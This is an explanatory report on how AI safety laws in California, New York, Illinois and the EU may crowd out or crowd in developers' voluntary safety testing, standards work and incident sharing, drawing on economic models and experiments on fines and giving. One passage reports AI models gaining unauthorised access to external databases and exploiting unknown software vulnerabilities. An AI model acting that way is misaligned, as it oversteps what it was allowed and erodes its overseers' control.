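# How public AI regulation affects private safety testing, standards-setting and incident sharing

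## Private AI safety work and the laws that now bear on it

Companies that develop advanced AI do a large part of the world's AI safety work themselves or invite outsiders to do it. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, help write technical standards, and tell one another, and sometimes the public, when something goes wrong. Before August 2025, no law in the United States or the European Union required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do this work. The EU and California have since made parts of it mandatory, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027.

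It is unclear how such laws affect the safety work companies were already doing. A developer whose own standards were stricter than the statute may relax them to the legal minimum. A careful developer may also do more once the law stops its rivals from skipping the work.

### Testing, standards and incident sharing

Testing means probing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and probing the safeguards that should keep users from accessing those abilities. Developers do most of it in-house. The results inform a developer's safety policy, the published document that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks (the state laws call it a frontier AI framework). Some developers also open their models to third-party evaluators, outside bodies that run their own tests. One of these, the Californian nonprofit METR, measures how long a task a model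 can finish without human help. Auditors, by contrast, check whether the company did what a law or its own policy requires.

Governments test models too. By mid-2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

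Standards turn good practice into written procedure. The international bodies ISO and IEC, whose drafting committees draw heavily on industry, publish ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The US standards agency NIST offers voluntary guidance on generative AI, called AI 600-1. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, writes more specialised papers on assessing severe risks. None of these documents is law, but lawyers already treat them as a guide to the law. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), for example, advises companies covered by the Californian act to align their safety policies with standards such as AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001.

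Incident sharing ranges from confidential to fully public. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities among themselves. Developers publish accounts of misuse they have caught and, occasionally, of their own failures. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects cases of harm largely from press reports, so it misses much of what happens inside companies.

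Watchdog groups grade developers on these practices, and the grades are about the closest thing to a baseline from before the state laws. CSIS cites several of them. The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, another watchdog, tracked how well companies kept the safety commitments that 20 of them had signed in Seoul in May 2024, and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Such grades rest heavily on what companies publish, so a company that does safety work without disclosing it can still score poorly.

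### Crowding out and crowding in

Economists use "crowding out" to mean that public activity reduces private activity of the same kind. The textbook example is a donor who gives less to a charity once the government starts to fund it. In AI safety, crowding out means that a public rule, payment or service reduces voluntary effort, and crowding in means that it increases voluntary effort.

Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator two months with each new model, and a new law then requires some evaluation before release without specifying how long it must last or who must do it. The developer may reduce its private effort by cutting the outside test to two weeks, because that satisfies the regulator and a longer test brings no further regulatory benefit. It may also carry on as before, so that the law changes only the test's legal status. Or it may increase its effort, for instance because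 misleading statements about risk now carry a fine and it wants firmer evidence for what it says. Finally, the state may build its own laboratory and take over the testing, and the developer then drops the evaluator.

That last outcome shows why private effort can fall without reducing safety. Private testing has shrunk, but total testing may have grown, and government testers with access to classified knowledge about weapons may do parts of it better. The change is for the worse if they have less skill or poorer access to the model than the evaluator they replaced.

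Counting only voluntary safety work can also mislead. Californian law has required large developers to publish a safety policy since 1 January 2026. A count of voluntary publications would have fallen sharply that day, even though the same documents were still online. It makes more sense to track both total safety work and disclosure and the amount that exceeds the legal minimum. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A law may bring the weakest developers up to the minimum while the strongest cut back towards it, which would improve the industry's average but weaken its best practice.

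### The laws in December 2026

Of the four laws that matter most, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were already binding in December 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the text of SB 53. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained its powers to enforce that chapter a year later. European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines. The other two laws are New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). National Law Review reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

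| Law | Covers | Main duties | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety policy; publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
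| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety policy and transparency reports as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
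| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or smaller ones that the EU designates | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The state laws count operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A developer that passes 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer under these laws. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to meet the safety policy and Illinois audit requirements.

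The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many more models. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the true numbers are probably higher. New York's act will add to what is publicly known, because it requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The EU also imposes lighter duties, covering technical documentation and copyright, on general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier.

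Much of the detail in European regulation is found outside the EU's AI Act itself. CSIS describes the Act's four duties for the most capable models as broadly worded. One is the duty to evaluate, the text of which is reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, but the article does not list the tests to run. A voluntary Code of Practice provides more specific measures for companies that sign it.

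The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Violations can add up, but a company of that size could pay for many before the money mattered much. All three state laws require smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the clauses that set the penalties in the table name only large frontier developers.

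Earlier versions of the state laws were tougher. California's first attempt, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Its fines would have reached 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. A March 2026 amendment cut both maximums by 90% and replaced the law's computing-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

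### The missing counterfactual

Determining whether SB 53 raised or lowered private effort requires knowing what the same companies would have done in the same months without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer commissioned ten outside tests in 2025 and fourteen in 2026. If it would have commissioned ten again without the law, the law crowded in four tests. If more capable models and alarming incidents would have led it to commission sixteen, the law crowded out two, even though the total rose. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, which is called the counterfactual. Researchers normally estimate it by finding something to compare with, but every obvious comparison for AI laws has problems.

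The simplest way to measure the laws' effect on private safety work, comparing 2025 with 2026, misses any voluntary work that companies had already done because they expected regulation. Developers had seen it coming for years. According to CSIS, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. Companies signed the Seoul commitments in the same spring that the EU was completing its AI Act, and Anthropic later proposed a transparency framework expressly as a recommendation to legislators. A company that adopts a safety policy in such a period may believe in it, but it may also be preparing for a law or hoping to head off a stricter one (forestalling).

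Industry practice also shaped the laws. In SB 53, the legislature found that major developers had already made safety policies an industry best practice, but that their reporting was still too inconsistent to protect the public. CSIS calls this "coevolution" and observes that the most demanding state bills failed while those resembling industry practice passed. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text did not; New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. When a law copies what the leading companies already do, those companies will barely change their behaviour when it takes effect, so the lack of change is weak evidence that laws in general don't affect private effort.

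Developers also could not be sure in early 2026 that SB 53 would last. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override them. A company that expected SB 53 to be struck down or overridden had reason to put off expensive changes, so it may have done less in the first year than it would under a settled law.

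Events in 2026 also changed behaviour directly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, notes that in the year after the law's passage models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human guidance. CSIS traces a good deal of federal activity to that episode. The White House, until then firmly against regulation, considered government review before release and settled in June on a voluntary scheme. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests. SB 53 required none of this, so simply comparing the number of tests before and after January 2026 would overstate the law's effect.

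Comparing companies works no better. In a larger industry, a researcher could compare firms just above the $500 million line with firms just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. Here there are only a handful of companies, so a change of leadership at one developer can move the average more than a statute does. Legislators also set the thresholds to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, so the two groups differ in the ways that matter for safety work.

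Comparing places doesn't provide a group unaffected by the laws either. Developers release the same models across the whole country, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state acts as a "de facto national compliance standard". A developer has little reason to keep a laxer safety policy for Texas. In Europe, it is hard to compare companies that signed the Code of Practice with those that refused, because most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission. The signatories also selected themselves, and they had a legal motive, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

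Even the raw figures are scarce. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 largely as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is not due until 2027. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. California will publish only anonymised totals, and the law exempts the underlying reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will not be able to link a change in reporting to a particular company.

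Differences between the three state laws allow some narrower tests. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. A developer that commissions one in 2026 or 2027 is therefore doing more than any of the three laws yet requires, though it may just be preparing for the Illinois requirement. If developers that already had audits make them less thorough once the requirement begins, that would be a fairly clear sign of crowding out, provided that researchers can see both the earlier and later audits.

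## How a legal minimum changes what firms invest in safety

Models let a researcher compare the same companies with and without a law, which is impossible with real companies. The models discussed here are small sets of equations about firms that care only about profit. They can't show what SB 53 did, but they show which conditions must hold for a legal minimum to reduce safety effort.

A legal minimum below a company's most profitable level of safety does not by itself give the company a reason to invest less. Suppose that level is 50 on some scale, and a new law requires at least 40. The law changes neither the company's costs nor what its customers will pay, so 50 is still the most profitable level and the company stays there. A company that does drop to the minimum must have another reason. The law may have weakened its employees' motivation to work carefully. Economists and psychologists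 have studied this possibility in experiments, and it might help explain why some firms in other industries cut their spending to a legal minimum. Or the law may have changed what other companies do, and the company is responding to them.

### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two companies that build one product in turn. A general-purpose developer, G, trains an AI model. A specialist, D, adapts it for a particular market, such as healthcare or law. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they choose. G brings the product to safety level b₀, and D raises it from there to b₁ and sells it. Revenue is r·b₁, so a safer product earns more. G receives a share δ of the revenue and D receives the rest:

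G's profit = δ·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

D's profit = (1 − δ)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, each further step costs more than the one before. D pays only for what it adds to G's work.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum for G, for D or for both. G then invests. D sees what G has done and either invests or walks away. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. G can predict how D will respond, so solving the game means starting with D's decision and reasoning backwards.

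In the case that Laufer and colleagues use, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1. If the companies split the revenue equally, each extra unit of safety brings D half a unit of revenue. D adds safety until the next increment costs as much as it earns, which happens after 0.25, regardless of the level G reached. G adds 0.25 by the same calculation. The product's safety level reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

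The regulator now bars D, but not G, from selling a product with safety below 0.49. The existing product, at 0.50, already passes. But if G does no safety work, D must supply the whole 0.49 itself or leave the market. Supplying it costs D 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so D stays, for a profit of 0.0049. G also receives 0.245 and has no safety costs, so it earns more than its previous profit of 0.1875. G therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

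A minimum of 0.40 does more damage. G earns 0.20 by doing nothing, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns without the law. D keeps 0.04, and the product's safety ends up at 0.40, a fifth lower than it would have been without the law. At a minimum of 0.375, G no longer gains by doing nothing, because half of 0.375 is the 0.1875 it earns anyway. Below that point the law changes nothing, so in this example only minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 make the product less safe. If G's share of revenue were a fifth instead of a half, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.50, because G would gain less from the work it pushes onto D.

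At 0.49, the law makes the product slightly less safe while almost doubling what the two companies spend in total. Their combined spending rises from 0.125 to 0.2401, all of it D's, because D now does all the safety work alone and the last improvements cost the most. A researcher who looked only at D would see its safety effort nearly double and might conclude that the law was working well.

### Regulation as a commitment device

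Regulation can also help in the same model. Suppose the regulator requires 0.50 from G and 1.00 from D. Both companies do exactly what the law requires, and safety doubles to 1.00. Each company earns 0.50 and has costs of 0.25, which leaves it with 0.25, more than it had without the law.

Both companies gain because each was investing less in safety than was best for the two together. Each pays the full cost of its own step but keeps only half of the revenue that step creates. Their combined profit is highest when each takes a step of 0.50, twice what either takes alone, and the two minimums require exactly those steps.

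A voluntary agreement to do this would fail because D moves last. Once G has invested 0.50, D can keep its promise, add another 0.50 and earn 0.25, or it can add its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125. D earns more by breaking its promise, which leaves G with 0.125, less than it started with. G can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. A legal minimum removes D's option of backing out, which makes it what economists call a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

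The table gives the results for an equal split of revenue, with two further cases worked from the same formulas.

| Minimum on G | Minimum on D | G's investment | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.293 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
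| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict minimum on D alone also brings safety to 1.00. G invests just enough to keep D from leaving and takes all the profit. If the minimum is above 2.00, neither company can make the product profitable, so it disappears from the market.

With a minimum on G alone, D still adds its usual 0.25, so safety cannot fall unless the minimum is so high that G gives up. The AI laws now in force are closest to this case, because their duties fall on the developers of the most capable models. A minimum below the 0.25 that G already invests changes nothing, so a statute that copies the leading developers' existing practice would probably change little. Regulating both companies can still backfire. With minimums of 0.10 on G and 0.49 on D, G cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.10 and the product's safety again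 ends up at 0.49.

### How far the backfiring result reaches

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some minimum on D slightly below the unregulated level of safety backfires. In a revised version for a 2025 conference, they let the companies choose performance as well as safety. Some minimum still backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both qualities without a law, provided that work on one doesn't make the other too expensive. Where the market produces no safety, a minimum can't backfire, because there is no voluntary effort to lose.

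Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't prevent backfiring either. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game over a grid of minimums and revenue splits, and found backfiring under each of three standard rules for how the companies might settle their split after learning of the law. Renegotiation can reduce the damage, however. If the companies in the original version's worked example, with a minimum of 0.49, choose the split that maximises their joint profit, G's share rises to about 88% and it invests 0.245, almost as much as before. Safety still falls to 0.49, but G's investment no longer collapses as it does when the split is fixed.

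Much more depends on the assumption that D can make up for whatever G leaves out. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives sloppy advice, because the firm selling it can add its own tests and filters. It is much less plausible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a specialist that adapts the model for hospitals can't protect the public from people who use the developer's own product directly. If G knew that nobody downstream could fix what it left out, it would have less to gain from leaving the work to D.

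The model also leaves out accidents and their victims. Danger to non-customers matters only if customers pay less for an unsafe product, so the finding that everyone gains from well-placed minimums means only that both companies make more profit.

The example also assumes perfect enforcement, so D either complies or leaves. Suppose instead that D expects a fine of only 0.01 for breaking the 0.49 minimum. If G did nothing, D would now stop at 0.25, risk the fine and earn 0.0525 instead of 0.0049. To make compliance worthwhile for D, G has to invest 0.14, more than half of what it invested before the law. The product still ends up at 0.49, but G can't shift all its work onto D when D can cheat.

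### When the specialists compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found that a legal minimum does not backfire. Tsoy's economic model has one provider that rents out an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. Further safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider does its safety training first. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell.

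A firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data carry over only partly to the firm's own task. β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. Training can reduce the part of the cost labeled b, but not the part labeled a.

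Each firm adds data until the next batch costs more than it saves. That happens at a fixed total, which Tsoy calls k_m, so the firm adds the difference between k_m and the provider's contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that k_m is 100 and the provider contributes the equivalent of 60, so the firm adds 40. A law requiring firms to reach 80 changes nothing, but if the law requires 120, the firms have to make up the difference. Tsoy shows that the provider never responds to such a law by investing less, and may invest more.

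Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their use of quadratic costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining is unlikely to explain much of it, because the minimum still backfired under three different bargaining rules. Comparing the two sets of formulas suggests a simpler cause. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated D adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, so any neglect by G shows up in the final product. The legal minimum makes D fill the gap up to a fixed level, and G takes advantage of this. Tsoy's firms already fill the gap up to a fixed level without a law. The provider has taken this into account, so a minimum below the firms' target gives it no new opportunity.

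The two papers disagree, in effect, about how downstream firms behave without regulation. Some firms may aim for a certain level of safety in the finished product, while others may do a customary amount of safety work on whatever model they rent. Neither paper has data on which is more common.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum can crowd out voluntary safety work without making the product less safe. Suppose the firms want a combined contribution of 100, with 60 coming from the provider and 40 from themselves. If a law makes the provider raise its contribution to 90, the firms cut theirs to 10, and the product is exactly as safe as before. The law makes the product safer only if it requires the provider to contribute more than 100. Similarly, while the firms are still adding data of their own, a subsidy to the provider only replaces their work, whereas a subsidy to the firms raises total safety.

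In this model, the provider's training helps all its customers, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry's total profit. The firms would gain if they all paid for more training, but each negotiates separately. In their own safety work, the firms invest more than would be best for total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals, and that gain partly cancels out across the industry. With two firms whose products are moderate substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains a third more from cutting its accident costs than the industry as a whole does. The chance to take business from rivals is the main reason competition raises safety in the model, although competition also lowers the profits that pay for safety work. A legal minimum that is too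 strict can drive firms to stop using AI, or the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The formula suits frequent, fairly small errors whose number falls smoothly as training data grow. It also ties the firm's target to what accidents cost the firm. A company can't lose more than it owns, so for a disaster much larger than the company, the same reasoning would produce a target far too low for the public. A legal minimum below that target would neither help nor harm.

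In the basic model, the provider has no reputation to protect and is not liable for accidents. If the regulator can move existing liability from the firms to the provider, only the access fee changes, because the provider charges the firms for the risk. Tsoy also assumes that audits and fines secure full compliance. If they did not, a firm facing a minimum of 120 might stop at its preferred 100 and hope to avoid an audit.

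### A race between developers

A developer may also fear that careful testing will let a rival finish first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race between two teams. In every round, a team either follows safety precautions, which costs money and keeps it at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skipped precautions has probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

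Suppose reckless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Earnings are measured in prizes over the time a careful race takes, ignoring the small costs and income along the way. Two careful teams earn 0.5 each. Two reckless teams finish sooner, so over the same time they would earn 0.75 each if nothing went wrong. With a 20% risk of disaster, they expect 0.6 each, so both do better than in a careful race. With a 50% risk, they expect only 0.375 each and would both prefer a careful race. But even at that risk, a reckless team facing a careful one expects 0.75, because it takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so each team is tempted to skip precautions.

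Han and colleagues model a population of such teams in which the more successful strategies spread by imitation. When p is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, recklessness spreads and leaves the teams better off. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, safe behaviour spreads without help. Between these thresholds, recklessness spreads even though the teams would do better if all were careful, so only this middle zone needs enforcement.

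In the model, a sanction slows a team down. If it applies to everyone who skips precautions and is strong enough to cut the reckless speed from 1.5 to 0.5, it discourages recklessness in the middle zone, as intended. But it also discourages recklessness in the low-risk zone, where recklessness is beneficial in the model, and so lowers total welfare. A regulator who knew the risk could confine the sanction to the middle zone, but the risk of a new technology may become clear only after it is widely used.

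Han and colleagues therefore let teams make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both teams agree. A team that then breaks it faces a sanction from its rival or from an institution such as the EU, but a team that refuses to pledge may take any risk without being punished. When risk is low, openly reckless teams prevail. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful teams keep their pledge and punish rivals who break theirs. Above that, teams behave safely without needing to pledge.

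The pledge works in the middle zone largely because the cooperative teams take precautions only with partners who have also pledged, and skip them against teams that refuse. A team that refuses therefore no longer races at full speed against a slow, careful rival, which had made recklessness so profitable. This is an uncomfortable way to secure safety, since it depends on responsible developers being willing to skip precautions against irresponsible ones. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in an alternative version where cooperative teams are careful whether or not the other side pledges.

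The case against blanket sanctions depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the gains of the team that took the risk and harms nobody else. In the example with a 20% risk, two reckless teams together earn 1.2 prizes, while careful ones earn 1.0. If a disaster also harmed the public by more than the value of the prize, that advantage would disappear, and careful development would be better even in the supposedly low-risk zone. The finding that universal rules over-regulate therefore doesn't follow for catastrophic risks from AI.

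Enforcement matters for pledges too. In the model, every breach is detected, yet some teams that pledge and cheat still survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the offender. They would presumably do better still if rivals could not see what they were doing. California's SB 53 resembles the pledge in that it penalises large developers for breaking their own published safety policies. But those developers must publish a policy, whereas teams in the model could decline to pledge, and that freedom protected low-risk work.

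## Crowding out of private giving and private motives

The companies in these models care only about profit, but some people who fund or carry out AI safety work have other motives. Donors fund independent evaluators and watchdogs, and some employees would test a model carefully even if nobody checked. Economists have two theories of how the state can reduce such effort, both called crowding out. According to the first, people want a public benefit to exist, so they pay less towards it when the government provides it. According to the second, rules and fines weaken people's own reasons for acting well.

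The difference matters if the state later withdraws. A donor who gave less because the government had taken over the work still cares about it and can start giving again, but an employee who has lost the motivation to be careful may not regain it when the rule ends.

### Gifts to a public good

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Published research on making AI models safer is one example. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, modelled people who each decide how much to give towards such a good. They found that a small redistribution of wealth among the givers doesn't change the total supply, because those who gain wealth increase their giving by as much as the others reduce theirs. The total also stays the same when the government taxes the givers and spends the money on the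 good itself.

Suppose two people have 90 each, and each one's satisfaction equals their own spending multiplied by the total supply of the good. Each gives 30, which makes the total 60 and leaves each of them 60 to spend. Neither can do better alone, because satisfaction is 60 × 60 = 3,600, and giving 10 more or 10 less would lower it to 3,500. Now the government taxes each person 10 and spends the 20 on the good. Both cut their gifts to 20. Each still has 60 to spend, and the total supply is still 60.

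The result doesn't hold if the tax takes more than people were giving. If the government takes 40 from each donor, both stop giving, but the supply rises from 60 to 80. The result also doesn't hold if the money comes from somebody who wasn't giving. A third person might have 50 and the same tastes, but give nothing because the other two already supply enough. If the government takes 20 from this person and spends it on the good, the two donors cut their gifts from 30 to about 23 each. Their gifts fall by about 13 in total, so the supply rises from 60 to about 67.

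Neutrality also requires that donors don't mind who pays. James Andreoni objected, in papers from 1989 and 1990, that people enjoy the act of giving as well as its result, and he called this enjoyment warm glow. People don't get it from paying a tax, so public money is an imperfect replacement for a gift. In the two-person example, suppose satisfaction has a third factor, the square root of the person's own gift. Each then gives 45 when there is no tax. If the government takes 10 from each and spends it on the good, each person's gift falls to about 38 instead of 35, and the total supply rises from 90 to nearly 96.

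### Donations to charities that receive grants

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, estimated how donations change when a charity receives a government grant. Using data on more than 8,000 charities, they found that private donations fall by about 75% of the grant. They attribute most of that fall to the charities, which put less effort into fundraising once they have the grant. They attribute at most 30% to donors' own reaction, such as giving less because they think their taxes already support the charity. The donors' share depends on the types of charity included, and in some versions donors react by giving slightly more.

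According to NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the study, for every $1,000 of grant money, donors give $41 more of their own accord, but the charity cuts its fundraising budget by $141. Each dollar of that budget would have brought in more than $5, so the cut costs the charity $757 in donations. Donations fall by $716 overall, or about 72% of the grant. Since the charity also saves the $141, it has about $425 more for its work than before the grant.

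When charities stop fundraising after receiving a government grant, Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring them to match part of it with new private donations. If donors were instead giving less because the state had already contributed, a government could do little except reduce its grants.

Research on giving as a whole is less consistent. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and found that about two thirds of the estimates pointed to crowding out. The IZA World of Labor review *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* found little evidence of it for gifts of money or time. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a count of negative estimates doesn't measure the size of the effects. The studies also measure different things. A grant gives the charity that receives it a reason to fundraise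 less, whereas higher public spending on a whole field may not.

Horne, Johnson and Van Slyke found in 2005 that most donors don't know how much public money charities receive. Donors who don't know about a grant can't cut their gifts in response. When donors do know, some may take the grant as a sign that the charity is good and give more.

### Fines and required minimums

The best-known evidence that a penalty can make behaviour worse comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late in each of 20 weeks in 1998. From week 5, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

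| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time, and 10 shekels was roughly what a babysitter charged for half an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they had to guess what the centre would do if they were late too often. It might even have expelled the child. The small fine led them to believe that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the centres dropped the fine.

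Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have kept parents punctual. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught increased. Drivers already faced a fine, so raising it was unlikely to change what they thought of the act, whereas the day-care centres introduced a penalty where there had been none.

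Later tests give weaker support for the day-care result. In an online survey that described the situation, a fine made respondents less willing to be late, and they returned to their original answers once it was removed. But people may act differently at the end of a working day than they say they would in a survey.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance to do real work. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants could break the agreement for free, while others had to pay the partner a small or a proportionate sum. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but participants whom a separate measure had classed as selfish worked more when breaking the agreement cost them money, and those classed as considerate worked less. When the payment went to the experimenter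 instead of the partner, the considerate participants kept the agreement more often. Penalties under public law normally go to the state, not the victim, so they are more like this last version than the day-care fine.

Most duties in the AI laws are minimums, and Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of a minimum in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. One participant, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, who could first impose a minimum. Imposing one lowered the average amount that agents did, even though it ruled out only the lowest choices, because many agents did less than they would have done if left free. Falk and Kosfeld's explanation was that the agents felt mistrusted, a reason for doing less that the profit-seeking companies in the earlier models don't have.

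Other researchers have since reproduced this hidden cost of control, but it depends on how the minimum is set. In one later experiment, it disappeared when the minimum applied to the principal as well as the agent. Kessler and Leider found in 2012 that effort often didn't fall when both sides had agreed to the minimum.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments on how incentives interact with people's ethical and social motives. Incentives often weakened those motives and less often strengthened them. The causes they discuss include that some people resent being controlled, and that incentives affect how people learn what to value. The effect on learning would take longer to appear than a laboratory session allows. They show that well-designed fines and subsidies can limit the harm to people's motives or even reinforce them.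 Their survey therefore supports care in how governments write and explain rules more than it supports having fewer rules.

### Donors, safety staff and companies in AI

No published study has measured either kind of crowding out in AI safety. How well the older evidence applies here depends on whether the law affects donors, employees or companies.

Donors who fund evaluators and watchdogs resemble the people in Bergstrom and colleagues' model in paying for something that benefits everyone. They may also be better informed than most donors. A foundation whose staff follow AI policy will notice when CAISI, the US government's testing centre, starts testing models from more developers, and may then move money away from a nonprofit that runs similar tests. But as in the example with the third person, complete crowding out is unlikely, because the taxes that pay for CAISI come from the whole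 population and very few taxpayers were funding AI safety. If a law makes developers supply the extra 20 at their own expense, donors also give less but the total still rises.

Donors will probably pull back more when the public work closely resembles what they were funding. Government testers can do part of an outside evaluator's work, but they can't easily replace a watchdog that criticises both companies and governments. The disclosures that AI laws require may even give such a watchdog more information to use. A donor who stops funding evaluations might therefore give the money to a watchdog instead. A study that looked only at the evaluator's accounts would record this as crowding out, even though the donor was still giving the same amount to AI safety.

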